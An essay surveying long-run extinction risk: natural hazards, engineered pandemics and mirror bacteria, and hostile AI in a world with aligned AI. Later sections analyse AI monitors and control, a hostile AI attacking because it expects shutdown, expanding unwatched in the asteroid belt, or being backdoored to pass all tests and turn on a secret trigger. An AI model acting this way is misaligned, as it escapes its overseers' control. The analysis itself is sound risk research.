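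Anyone who can push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. Baum thinks this unlikely, because people who wanted to cause harm would have easier ways to do it. But large natural impacts are so rare that even unlikely misuse could matter. If the ability to move five-kilometre asteroids created even a 1 in 1 million yearly chance that somebody would use it to destroy humanity, it would add more risk than it removed. The case for deflection therefore depends on who controls it. Detection systems are much safer to build in advance, and would also help people notice an asteroid that somebody had moved.

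Volcanoes are a more frequent danger than asteroids, and nobody has a proven way to prevent an eruption. 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* reports an estimate from Ord's book that a supervolcano is 100 times as likely as asteroids and comets combined to cause a civilisation-threatening catastrophe in the next century. Baum cites an estimate that eruptions of at least a trillion tonnes happen about once in 17,000 years, though an older estimate was once in 1.1 million. If the newer estimate is right, most of these eruptions must be survivable. A total natural extinction risk below 1 in 87,000 a year means that fewer than one in five of them would kill everyone, and a total below 1 in 870,000 means fewer than one in fifty.

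The eruption of Toba in Indonesia, about 74,000 years ago, was about ten times larger than that threshold. Archaeologists have found that people in South Africa thrived both before and after it, and recent climate modelling suggests that the parts of Africa where humans lived cooled by less than 4°C. These findings are evidence against researchers' earlier view that the eruption nearly wiped out humanity. Flood basalts, which are much larger outpourings of lava, are a more likely cause of extinction. They occur about once every 20 to 30 million years, and scientists have linked some of them to mass extinctions.

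*AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that an AI civilisation could easily survive a few years without sunlight by using nuclear power or stored energy, and predicts that such a civilisation would last for at least millions of years. But the argument concerns institutions run by AI, which would not need humans for anything, and humans would need food as well as energy to survive those years without sunlight.

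A person's diet supplies about 100 watts. If indoor farms turned 1% of their electricity into energy in edible food, each person would need about 10 kilowatts. Feeding eight billion people this way would take about four times as much power as the world now uses in all forms, but ten large power stations could feed a million. A much richer economy might save everyone by combining indoor farms with large food stores. Saving enough people to prevent extinction would cost far less, but someone would have to keep the equipment and stores ready through the thousands of years between disasters.

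### Exploding stars, the Sun and the vacuum

A nearby supernova or gamma-ray burst could damage the ozone layer and expose people and crops to dangerous ultraviolet light. Baum cites an estimate of 3 in 1 billion a year for stellar explosions that threaten the Earth. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues list somewhat higher frequencies, at once in 100 million years for supernovae and once in 170 million for gamma-ray bursts. Baum thinks that protecting a civilisation from these explosions would take engineering on an astronomical scale. Shelters and indoor farms might keep some people alive through the weaker ones.

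The brightening of the Sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, but it adds nothing to the yearly risk of extinction before then. *AGI and Lock-in* estimates that all complex life will die out in 1 to 2 billion years. Baum mentions that an advanced civilisation could shade the planet or move it further from the Sun. It would also have had plenty of time to settle elsewhere.

Vacuum decay is more speculative. Physicists do not know whether empty space is in its most stable state. If it isn't, a bubble of a more stable state could form by chance and expand at the speed of light, destroying everything it reached. It would arrive without warning, and no known technology could stop it.

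*How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) tried to set an upper limit on the rate of such events without relying on the Earth's survival. If vacuum decay were common, few regions of space would last long enough to form planets late, so most observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed quite late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Tegmark and Bostrom multiplied an estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each time *t* by exp(−*t*/*τ*), the chance that a region had survived until then, where *τ* is the average time before a catastrophe. If *τ* were below 1.1 billion years, the chance of an observer's planet forming as late as the Earth did would be less than 0.1%. They concluded that sterilising catastrophes strike a given planet at most about once in a billion years.

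The physicist Adrian Kent disputed this in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*. An asteroid can destroy only a planet that already exists, so frequent impacts would not make observers more likely to live on early planets. Tegmark and Bostrom's argument works only for catastrophes that would also have stopped the planet from forming. Vacuum decay is one of those, so the limit still seems to hold where it is most needed. Thomas would make the limit stricter by counting the universe's whole 13.7 billion years as evidence. This gives an average wait of at least 4.5 billion years at the 5% level, compared with Tegmark and Bostrom's 2.5 billion.

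Some physicists have taken faster vacuum decay seriously for theoretical reasons. *Observational Selection Effects in Quantum Cosmology* (2007) considers a universe with a half-life of at most 19 billion years, short enough to avoid an infinite future full of observers formed by random fluctuations. Even at Tegmark and Bostrom's limit of 1 in 1 billion a year, the chance of vacuum decay in a million years would be only 0.1%.

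### How long humanity could survive nature alone

| Assumption | Yearly risk | Chance of surviving 10,000 years | 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit from 200,000 years of survival | 1 in 87,000 | 89% | 0.001% |
| Ord's estimate | 1 in 1 million | 99% | 37% |
| Known large catastrophes, if all were fatal | 1 in 4.7 million | 99.8% | 81% |
| Ord's estimate, cut a hundredfold by protections | 1 in 100 million | 99.99% | 99% |
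| Only stellar explosions and vacuum decay remain | 1 in 250 million | over 99.99% | 99.6% |

The third row adds up five-kilometre asteroids, flood basalts, supernovae, gamma-ray bursts and vacuum decay. It leaves out smaller eruptions such as Toba. The last row uses the estimate Baum cites for stellar explosions and Tegmark and Bostrom's limit for vacuum decay.

Over 10,000 years, natural threats are minor even without new protections. On Ord's estimate, humanity would be more likely than not to die out over a million years, and a 99% chance of surviving that long would require the hundredfold cut in risk. To achieve that cut, protections would have to work at least 99 times in 100, in a period that might include about sixty very large eruptions. Asteroid defences would not help against natural threats nobody has identified, but food and power sources that don't depend on the sun would help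 against almost anything that ended harvests.

By Ord's estimates, natural threats make up less than a thousandth of this century's total existential risk, so removing them would hardly change the current yearly risk. They would become important if AGI removed nearly all other dangers, because natural risk alone would make surviving for a million years unlikely.

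## Engineered pandemics and weapons not yet invented

Ord puts the existential risk from engineered pandemics this century at 1 in 30, or about 1 in 3,000 a year, which is more than 300 times his estimate for asteroids, volcanoes and exploding stars combined. He gives the same 1 in 30 to man-made dangers that nobody has foreseen. Both figures are personal judgements, but if they are roughly right, AGI could not keep humanity safe for long unless it did more to stop such weapons than to help people build them.

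Disease is the main concern because pathogens copy themselves, so a small group could do damage far out of proportion to its resources. Natural selection favors pathogens that spread, and killing everyone doesn't help them do so, but someone designing a pathogen might want to kill everyone. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part I*, a post from the biosecurity team at the funder Coefficient Giving, attributes more than 99% of the biological risk of extinction to technology.

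### What AI adds for attackers today

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped lab to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the leading large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) of mid-2025, with the safety filters off.

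Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. So few people succeeded that the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. When Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62). People with AI also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps.

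The result was weak partly because the models often gave incorrect advice, according to a review of the transcripts in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). Models from 2026 are more accurate, so the trial probably understates what a novice could do with AI now. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that a lack of laboratory experience was never much of a safeguard.

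AI helps more with work done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to LLMs raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The study's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, which is slightly higher than the roughly 3.4-fold gain in accuracy. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than novices, because they ask better questions and can judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign of this in the one task where they checked, but nearly all their participants were beginners.

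Developers' tests of newer models also have limits. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of whether an early version of the company's Beam model gave a novice more help than Kimi K3, a rival model, in planning how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The trial covered one pathogen, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Comparing Beam with a rival is a sensible way to judge whether releasing it adds risk, but it doesn't measure the total risk. If each new model is slightly more helpful than the last, many releases could together increase the danger greatly without any one of them looking alarming.

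Specialised models can already design simple viruses. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to write complete viral genomes, and sixteen of these became viruses that infected and killed bacteria but do not infect people.

These results are weak evidence about AGI, which by definition could do everything an expert virologist can do. An attacker's lack of skill would then protect nobody if the AI agreed to help. The remaining protections would be the AI's refusal, controls on materials, and defences against the disease itself. A paper from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy estimates that secure and universal screening of orders for synthetic DNA could cut unauthorised access more than a hundredfold. The United States imposed new rules on such orders in late 2026, according to Homeland Security Newswire. But a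 hundredfold cut in access would do little to reduce the risk if AI made a hundred times as many people capable of using the DNA.

### A world immune to pandemics

Shulman (2020) expects biological risk to end because defenders don't need to know which pathogen is coming. His paper, *Envisioning a world immune to global catastrophic biological risks*, argues that cheap genetic sequencing, physical barriers, sterilisation and robots could contain any new disease immediately, whether natural or a weapon. People could put these defences in place before an attack, and the research would give attackers little help. *The Four Pillars*, a later post by the same writer as *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part I*, turns a similar idea into targets. It starts from the fact that every pathogen has to enter a body before it can do harm, and that one capable of causing a catastrophe has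 to spread widely, which makes it detectable.

Detection must come early enough for people to act. *The Four Pillars* asks for a month's warning before most of the world is infected. If infections double every three days, they double ten times in a month, growing about 1,000-fold. The disease must therefore be detected when only about 0.1% of people have caught it. The hardest case is what *Securing Civilization Against Catastrophic Pandemics* calls a stealth pandemic, which spreads with few symptoms and causes severe harm years later. Waiting for sick people to arrive at hospitals would then take too long, so laboratories would have to continuously sequence samples from sewage, airports and eventually ordinary buildings.

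Attackers could use AI to redesign a pathogen to evade screening, but defenders could also use AI to do the screening. *The Four Pillars* argues that recognising something dangerous should be easier than inventing it. This is plausible if the defenders' AI is as good as the attackers' and has samples from everywhere. It isn't guaranteed, because defenders have to check everything, and missing one threat could be enough for an attack to succeed.

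Once a warning comes, people have to stop the disease from spreading. If each infected person would otherwise infect *R* others, testing and isolation must prevent more than 1 − 1/*R* of those infections, which is 90% when *R* is 10. Shulman gives the example of the Italian town of Vò, where universal testing during the COVID-19 pandemic found 3% of people infected, then 0.3% ten days later, and then none. Containment is easier in a town that everyone is watching, but people would have much stronger reasons to cooperate against a disease that killed most of those it infected.

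Masks can protect the people who have to keep working. *The Four Pillars* favours reusable rubber respirators, which typically let through less than 1% of particles. If everyone wears one that also filters the air they breathe out, the two masks between any two people cut exposure by a factor of 100 × 100, or 10,000. The United States might need to protect 12 to 45 million workers to keep power, water and hospitals running. Forty million respirators at $50 each would cost $2 billion, and they can last more than ten years in storage.

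People also need clean places to eat and sleep. Ultraviolet lamps, filters and disinfectant vapours could clean the air in existing buildings. *The Four Pillars* sets a target of cutting exposure by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000 within two weeks, using materials already to hand. Nobody has yet shown that ordinary people could do this.

Shulman considered a far more thorough defense, which was living at standards inspired by the highest-security biological laboratories. He found that such laboratories cost between $700 and $1,200 per square foot, close to the price of a home in San Francisco. He guessed that with years of warning some rich countries could convert to these standards using today's technology, but only with an effort like that of the Second World War. AI and robots could make this affordable by multiplying the world's wealth, and robots could do outdoor jobs without becoming infected.

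Even these laboratories have accidents, which Shulman estimates at one per hundreds of worker-years. At one per 500 worker-years, a sealed city of a million people would have about 2,000 breaches a year. The city could survive this if each breach infected only a few people and others could quickly isolate them, so the barriers depend on detection and testing.

Vaccines and drugs are the last layer, meant to let people take off their masks. They would probably come too late to stop the first wave, because a vircan spread faster than anyone can distribute them. *The Four Pillars* leaves open whether medicine could defeat every possible weapon, although its author suspects it could. AI would help most directly with this layer. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, partly to speed up the discovery of medicines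 and vaccines.

When Shulman wrote, universal physical defences seemed affordable only after AGI had made the world very rich. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part I* now argues that existing respirators and air filters might be enough. If that is right, much of the biological risk could disappear before AGI, and less of the reduction would be due to AGI. It would also mean humanity could already have bought much of this protection but has not done so.

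### Mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria would severely test these defences because they would not depend on human contact to spread. Many biological molecules can exist in a left-handed or a right-handed form, and for each type of molecule, all known organisms use the same form. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made one, and evolution can't produce one from existing life.

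Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that somebody might eventually create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. The 38 scientists included several who had hoped to create such bacteria themselves. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so mirror bacteria might infect people, animals and plants with little resistance. Viruses and many predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check could not attack them either. The group could not rule out lethal infections across a large fraction of plant and animal species, and recommended that nobody create such organisms "in the absence of compelling evidence for reassurance".

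Most of the defences would work less well than they do against a virus that passes between people:

| Defence | Virus that spreads between people | Mirror bacteria in soil and dust |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Sequencing can find it | Ordinary sequencing might miss it, because it relies on enzymes that read natural DNA |
| Isolation | Stops transmission | Does not help, because the surroundings are infectious |
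| Respirators | Two masks cut exposure 10,000-fold | One mask cuts it 100-fold |
| Clean buildings | Useful | Essential, for as long as the bacteria persist |
| Medicines | Could end the emergency | Might protect people, but not the rest of nature |

WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) says that only a few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria. It should be possible to develop new drugs and vaccines for humans, but probably not for every affected species. Adamala and colleagues think countermeasures are very unlikely to stop or reverse the spread, mainly because nobody could deploy them throughout the natural world.

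Humanity might still survive. According to *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part I*, existing equipment is good enough to protect a household even against mirror bacteria, and biological threats in general are unlikely to kill everyone directly. The paper cites a study finding that factories could make enough food from natural gas to feed hundreds of millions of people if all crops vanished. That would leave billions without food, but would prevent extinction if the survivors kept their equipment running.

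A pandemic ends, but mirror bacteria established in the soil would be a state risk, meaning one that continues for as long as they remain there. Every later generation would have to keep filters and sealed buildings working. A civilisation with AGI could probably do this better than one without it, but it would have lost the safeguard that makes many natural disasters survivable, which is that a few people could go back to living off the land.

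Other scientists doubt that the danger is so great. Perrin, an immunologist, told the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) that the warning lacked a deeper discussion of how the immune system might respond and of the many drugs that could help. Speakers at a US National Academies workshop said that natural barriers might prevent anyone from making a self-replicating mirror organism, and that much about the subject was uncertain. Making one to find out would be unsafe, but research on how individual mirror molecules interact with immune systems would reduce the uncertainty, and Adamala and colleagues recommend it.

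Because defence is so uncertain, most effort since 2024 has gone into prevention. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, argue that prevention must succeed before the first mirror organism exists, because containment may be impossible afterwards. They want the United States to work with China, and they treat defences as a limited fallback. UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a global moratorium. A biosecurity expert quoted in The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* was disappointed that no moratorium followed immediately.

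According to the 2024 warning, the ability to make mirror life was "likely at least a decade away", an estimate the WHO repeated in February 2026. The estimate does not assume AGI. If AGI did ten years of biology in one, the time left to agree on a ban would also shrink tenfold. But aligned AI might refuse to help make mirror bacteria, and little would be lost if it did, since chemists can make useful mirror molecules in other ways.

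### Whether alignment is enough

Mirror bacteria belong to a wider class of possible inventions that would give a few people the power to destroy everyone. Bostrom considered this class in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn with no way to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). Humanity has never drawn a black one, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom argued that if people had been able to make a nuclear bomb in a kitchen from common materials, cities could hardly have survived.

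Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world gets much better at policing individuals and settling disputes between countries. He defines devastation as at least the death of 15% of the world's population or the loss of more than half of economic output for over a decade. That threshold is far below extinction, so the hypothesis could be true even if no invention could kill everyone.

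In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, applies the idea to artificial superintelligence (ASI). He argues that people have worried too much about machines escaping control, and that the real danger is the power ASI would confer, regardless of who held it.

Nielsen argues that deep knowledge of nature can be used for both good and ill. Quantum mechanics led to modern electronics and medicine, and it also helped lead to nuclear weapons. An ASI that understood nature well enough to provide the benefits could therefore also find "recipes for ruin", his name for cheap and simple ways to kill nearly everyone. An aligned ASI might refuse to share them, but people disagree about what a system should refuse to do, whereas understanding the world is a clear technical goal. Armies, spies and believers in free information would all want fewer refusals. He concludes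 that unrestricted systems would spread, and mentions that the biologist Kevin Esvelt retrained an open model for a few hundred dollars to be far more helpful with dangerous biology.

Some people would misuse such technologies. Nielsen's example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with more than 10,000 members, whose leaders tried to end the world with chemical and biological weapons in the 1990s. Their attacks had limited success, partly because they lacked competence that ASI could supply. Nielsen concludes that alignment research may even increase the danger, because it makes AI more attractive to customers and so speeds up the arrival of ASI.

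Governments might be more dangerous than cults. In a separate essay, Shulman looked at past laboratory accidents and the Soviet biological weapons programme, which tried to develop deadly pandemic diseases but failed with the technology of the 1980s. If a similar programme succeeded in future, past accident rates suggest that one of its pathogens would escape within a few decades. He considers an accident more likely than deliberate use in war. An AI that counts as aligned because it does whatever its government wants would presumably help such a programme.

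Nielsen's claim that alignment is not sufficient seems right. His stronger claim, that alignment work makes things worse, depends on how much it speeds up ASI and on what people would build without it, and he estimates neither. He also does not show that a recipe for ruin exists, and he acknowledges that nobody knows of one yet. His argument assumes, too, that dangerous AI will eventually spread to people who want to use it. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, partly agrees, finding that controls such as export bans may delay AI's spread without containing it permanently. Sytsma concludes that in the long run governments should control the things people need to cause harm with AI models, which for disease would include synthetic DNA and laboratory equipment.

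Nielsen thinks the best objection is that humanity would respond to new threats as it always has, with ASI to help. He replies that defences might not arrive in time. An attacker with a copy of last year's AI would face defenders with much better AI and vastly more money, but neither advantage would help if attacks were cheap enough and defence hard enough.

### Whether defence catches up

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe used simple models of ground invasions and attacks on software to study how the balance between attack and defence changes when both sides invest more. In both models, extra investment by the two sides favours the attacker while investment is low and the defender once it is high. An army that can guard only a few points on a border leaves gaps that a larger enemy is better able to exploit, but with enough troops it can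 cover the whole border.

A simplified version of the software case follows the same pattern. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and the attacker and the defender each have a probability *p* of finding any one of them. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed, so the probability that he can use any given flaw is *p* × (1 − *p*). If both sides make little effort and *p* is 1%, he has about a 10% chance of getting in. At 50%, his chance is 94%. At 99%, it drops back to about 10%, because the defender has fixed nearly every flaw.

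If AI multiplied the effort on both sides, it could therefore make the world more dangerous for a while and then safer. Whether disease follows this pattern depends on what defenders try to block. There are far too many possible pathogens to prepare a drug against each, and according to *The Four Pillars*, that approach is doomed against a determined enemy. But there are only a few ways into the human body, and breathing is the hardest to protect. Masks and clean air block these routes whatever the pathogen is, so enough spending on them could plausibly protect them all. People could keep mirror bacteria out of a building this way, but not out of a forest.

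Suppose that AI and human scientists will eventually invent *n* weapons capable of killing everyone, that each will exist for *L* years before there is a complete defence against it, and that in each of those years somebody uses it with probability *u*. The total risk of extinction is then about *n* × *L* × *u*. With ten such weapons, five years without a defence against each, and a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of use, the risk is about 5%. If AI shortened the wait for a defence to six months, the risk would fall to about 0.5%. If AI also made each weapon ten times as likely to be used in a given year, the risk would return to about 5%.

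The speed of invention does not affect the total in this calculation, so AI could invent all ten weapons in one year without raising it, provided that the defences followed as quickly as before. They might follow more slowly, because even if AI designed ten vaccines at once, factories would still have to make them and people would still have to take them. For a weapon with no defence, *L* would have no limit, and the risk would accumulate every year until somebody used the weapon.

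### Running out of inventions

Some optimists expect dangerous surprises to end because there are only so many things to invent. If humanity survived to technological maturity, when people or AI have invented nearly everything feasible, few catastrophic inventions would be left to discover.

Suppose each decade has a 1 in 1,000 chance, or about 1 in 10,000 a year, of an invention that nobody can stop and that kills everyone. Over a thousand years, or a hundred decades, the chance of at least one such invention is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%. The risk after that depends on whether there are still such inventions left to make.

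| Years from now | Chance of survival if inventions never run out | If they run out after 1,000 years | If AI makes the same 1,000 years of inventions in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 37% | 90% | 90% |
| 1 million | nil | 90% | 90% |

In the last column, AI compresses a thousand years of risk into one decade, with a yearly risk of about 1%. That decade would be far more dangerous than the years before it. But humanity's chance of surviving a million years would be the same as if it had reached maturity slowly, and much better than if it never reached maturity. So AI could cause a burst of dangerous inventions and still make the distant future safe.

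The 1 in 1,000 figure is only an illustration, and so is the assumption that a thousand years of progress at the present pace would exhaust the inventions. Nobody knows how many there are. A long period without a major discovery would be weak evidence that technology had matured, since physicists in the late nineteenth century had little idea that nuclear weapons were possible. An AGI with a much better understanding of physics might be able to provide stronger evidence by proving that some dangers are impossible.

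The order of inventions could matter more than their number. If aligned AI worked on detection, clean air and vaccines before the most dangerous parts of biology, some inventions that would otherwise be catastrophic might be harmless by the time they arrived. Nielsen supports this approach, known as differential technological development, though he notes that it often pays less than building AI models. It would not help against an invention with no possible defence, where the only protection is that nobody makes or uses it.

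Old weapons would also remain a threat after the last new one had been invented. At technological maturity, everyone with access to advanced AI would have the complete list of known weapons and the known defences against them. For good odds of surviving a million years, people would have to keep the combined risk from these weapons below 1 in 100 million a year. They would need to maintain masks, filters and detectors for all that time, perhaps without ever needing to use them.

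## Hostile AI in a world that already has aligned AI

Even if the first AGI were aligned, someone could later build a hostile one, or steal an aligned one and change its goals. This danger would remain part of the yearly risk for as long as anyone could make AI.

Shulman was optimistic partly because he expected aligned AI to block threats from misaligned AI. A commenter on *The discount rate is not zero* questioned why anyone should expect aligned AI to ward off such attacks at least 99.9% of the time. The commenter guessed that hostile AI alone could carry a 1–5% risk of extinction per century, or about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,950 a year. Humanity would have a 37% chance of surviving ten thousand years at the lower rate and a 0.6% chance at the higher one.

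### Why a newcomer might find no room to grow

Shulman (2022), in *Comment on 'The discount rate is not zero'*, replied that a later hostile AI would find no "free energy" left. The first AGIs could multiply explosively because nearly all the energy and matter they could use lies idle today. He thinks the Solar System could support trillions of AGIs for every human now alive. If aligned AGIs take up those resources first, a later hostile AI cannot repeat the explosion, and would start out vastly outnumbered and without special advantages. AI police would also be so abundant that they could probably detect it, or prevent anyone from creating it. Another participant added that aligned AI could quickly defeat or contain any hostile AI that did appear, and keep later ones short of resources.

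When asked what risk would remain in such a world, Shulman said it was more like 1 in 1 million per century, or 1 in 100 million a year. His estimate covers every danger, not only hostile AI, except the possibility that the world is a simulation someone could switch off. He compared the risk to the chance of meeting an alien civilisation but gave no further calculation, and the commenter gave none for the 1–5% either.

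The two estimates differ by a factor of at least 10,000, but the commenter was averaging over many uncertain futures, while Shulman was describing a world that had already become safe. Someone could be 90% confident of reaching Shulman's world and think that hostile AI would otherwise carry a 10% risk per century. Their overall estimate for the first century would be about 1%, the same as the commenter's. But they would still give humanity an 89% chance of surviving a million years, because nearly all the risk would come from the futures in which the defences don't work.

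*AGI and Lock-in* makes a similar argument about what it calls a dominant institution. This institution would have uncontested military and economic power, and as many reliably aligned AGIs as it wanted. The AGIs would do all the essential work, so nobody could harm the institution by going on strike. An enemy would instead have to take active steps against it, which the institution could watch for. At the extreme, it could assign one AGI to watch each person, and another to watch each AI that it did not fully trust.

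The paper argues that this would eventually be affordable. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight chips that together could probably match or exceed the processing power of a human brain. At that price, a watcher for each of eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly six times the output of the world economy. If the price of computing fell a hundredfold, this would cost about $7 trillion a year, or 6% of today's output. The paper reports past price falls of 6-fold to 300-fold per decade, and predicts that AGI will also make the world much richer.

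According to the paper, the institution probably wouldn't need such complete surveillance. It might be enough to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, assembling a rival power or escaping into space. But the paper claims only that this kind of control is feasible, and leaves open whether the world would ever create such an institution. Rethink Priorities calls its conclusions speculative and asks what freedoms people would have to give up for protection.

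### Attacks that need few resources

Having more aligned AI than hostile AI helps most in a contest for resources. Suppose aligned AI controls 99% of the world's resources and a hostile AI controls 1%. The aligned side can divide itself into 99 parts, each with as many resources as the hostile AI, and each part can copy whatever the hostile AI does to gain influence. On average, the aligned side should keep about 99% of the resources. This assumes that humans with aligned AI can match any plan a hostile AI could use to gain influence, which AI researchers call the strategy-stealing assumption.

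Copying a hostile AI's strategy doesn't help defenders if the AI's only goal is destruction. If it releases a deadly disease, for example, releasing another would not protect anyone. As with any engineered pandemic, the outcome depends on whether a defence exists and how quickly people can use it.

*AGI and Lock-in* argues that a serious attack on the institution would probably require many dangerous actions, any of which could give the attacker away. If the guards had an even chance of noticing each step, a twenty-step attack would have about a one in a million chance of escaping notice, compared with one in four for a two-step attack. The paper therefore treats cybersecurity as the main concern. A single hack might cause trouble everywhere in a world with very centralised power, but would do much less harm in a decentralised one.

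The yearly risk also depends on how often serious attacks happen. It is roughly the number of attacks per year multiplied by the chance that each one succeeds.

| Serious attacks | Yearly risk if defenders stop 99.9% | If defenders stop 99.9999% |
|---|---|---|
| One a century | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| One a year | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| A hundred a year | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |

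If humanity faced one serious attack every ten years and defenders stopped 99.9% of them, the risk would be 1% per century, the commenter's lower figure. To reach Shulman's figure with the same number of attacks, defenders would have to stop all but one in 10 million. Shulman expects abundant police to make attacks rare as well as hopeless, which would greatly reduce the risk. But nobody knows how often people would try, and defenders could not confirm from experience that they were stopping all but one in 10 million.

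Some people expect attack and defence to stay roughly in balance, as they usually have in past wars. In the discussion of *The offense defense balance rarely changes*, commenters replied that the size of the swings matters more than whether the balance eventually returns to normal, because one large enough swing towards attack would kill everyone before defence could recover.

A hostile AI could also have a special advantage, contrary to Shulman's assumption, if it had a better design than its guards. *AGI and Lock-in* admits that an aligned AI may not understand what a much more capable one is doing. The institution might therefore have to stay at the frontier of AI technology, possibly by banning anything better. That could be difficult. Rethink Priorities points out that developers may have to accept less capable AI to keep it aligned, and a hostile AI's makers need not accept the same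 limit. Large numbers of aligned AIs could make up for a small gap in capability, since several weaker AIs can check the work of a slightly stronger one, but it's much less clear that they could make up for a large gap.

### Careful defenders and reckless attackers

Defenders who care about people and property cannot do everything an attacker can. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argues that good AGIs would fail to stop bad ones in many scenarios. His reasons include an advantage for attackers, a lack of resources, and people's unwillingness to trust even good AGIs with the necessary power.

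The law could be another obstacle. The post *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that the people and companies who control defensive AI must obey the law. The law might forbid their AI to do what is needed to stop a hostile one. This matters most for private defenders, or when the hostile AI is running in a country that won't let foreigners interfere. It matters less in Shulman's scenario, where the defenders are the police, though somebody would still have to give them wide powers in advance.

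Caution would be especially risky while there was still room to grow. Suppose a hostile AI starts with a millionth of the defenders' resources. If both sides double every year, the ratio stays the same. If the hostile AI doubles every six months because it ignores property rights and pollution, it catches up in about twenty years. Defenders could probably find a hostile AI that was building factories on Earth long before then. They might not find one in the asteroid belt if people had decided to leave the asteroids alone and nobody was watching them. Aligned AI can therefore leave some resources unused without undermining Shulman's argument, but only if it guards them.

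Thiessen argues in *Michael Thiessen's Shortform* that an AI protecting a house can't just wait for an attack, because another AI could cut off the power or destroy its processor with a laser. To be safe, it would have to monitor and control a much larger part of the world, possibly all of it. This is a good reason to think that many private guards, each protecting its own owner, would be a poor substitute for Shulman's police, and to worry about how much power the police would need.

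A hostile AI might decide not to attack. Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, thinks no single AI will ever be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise. He expects unaligned AIs to seek legal rights and trade their labour for property, because they can gain more from cooperating. If he is right, being outnumbered would deter most hostile AIs, as well as making them easier to defeat.

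The presence of aligned AI wouldn't deter every hostile AI. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* explains why an AI might attack despite poor odds. The AI might expect its developers to shut it down anyway, in which case a small chance of winning would be better than none. It might also misjudge its chances, or want something narrower than control of the world. Weak, early attacks that failed would at least give defenders practice.

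Byrnes concludes that the only feasible ways to prevent out-of-control AGI may be extreme, such as forcibly stopping anyone from creating AGI, relying on friendly AGIs that don't let humans correct them, or building a massive defence system. Seth Herd, commenting on the multipolar post, thinks the only strategies likely to work in the long term are stopping the spread of AGI and a benevolent takeover. Both conclusions are compatible with Shulman's claim that the risk could become very low, because his AI police would be a massive defence system. But they suggest that the world wouldn't be safe just because most AI was aligned and its owners were free to use it as they liked.

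### Guards that fail together

Even trillions of AI guards would offer little protection if one trick could defeat them all. Suppose an attacker must get past 100 guards, each of which misses one attack in ten. If they fail independently, the chance that all of them miss the same attack is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. But if they are copies of one model, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the attacker has found an input that fools that model, the attack has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding, however many copies there are. If one such attack came each year, and success meant extinction, humanity would have a 37% chance of surviving a thousand years.

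*AGI and Lock-in* suggests several ways to keep AI guards reliable. The institution could run many systems with slightly different backgrounds and take a majority vote. Voting works well against random errors, but not against an error that all the voters share. The institution could also reset the systems often to a state it had thoroughly tested. Copies that had spent less time on a task, and so had less chance to go wrong, could supervise those that had spent more.

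Testing can find some shared errors, but testers can't produce every possible input. The paper gives the example of a number made by multiplying two enormous primes. Testers who know only the product would find it practically impossible to work out the primes, but an AI that was shown them could check them with a single multiplication. It could therefore behave perfectly in every test and turn hostile only when somebody showed it the right pair. The institution could put an AI under extra supervision whenever such an unprecedented input appeared, or read its internal computations to find out what it would do. According to the paper, it is more likely than not that an institution willing to pay could eventually build AGI whose computations it could read well enough to do this.

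Using models with different designs from different developers would help, but models that learned from similar data by similar methods could still have the same weakness. Variety is also in tension with quality, because the developers of the safest known design would have good reason to use it everywhere.

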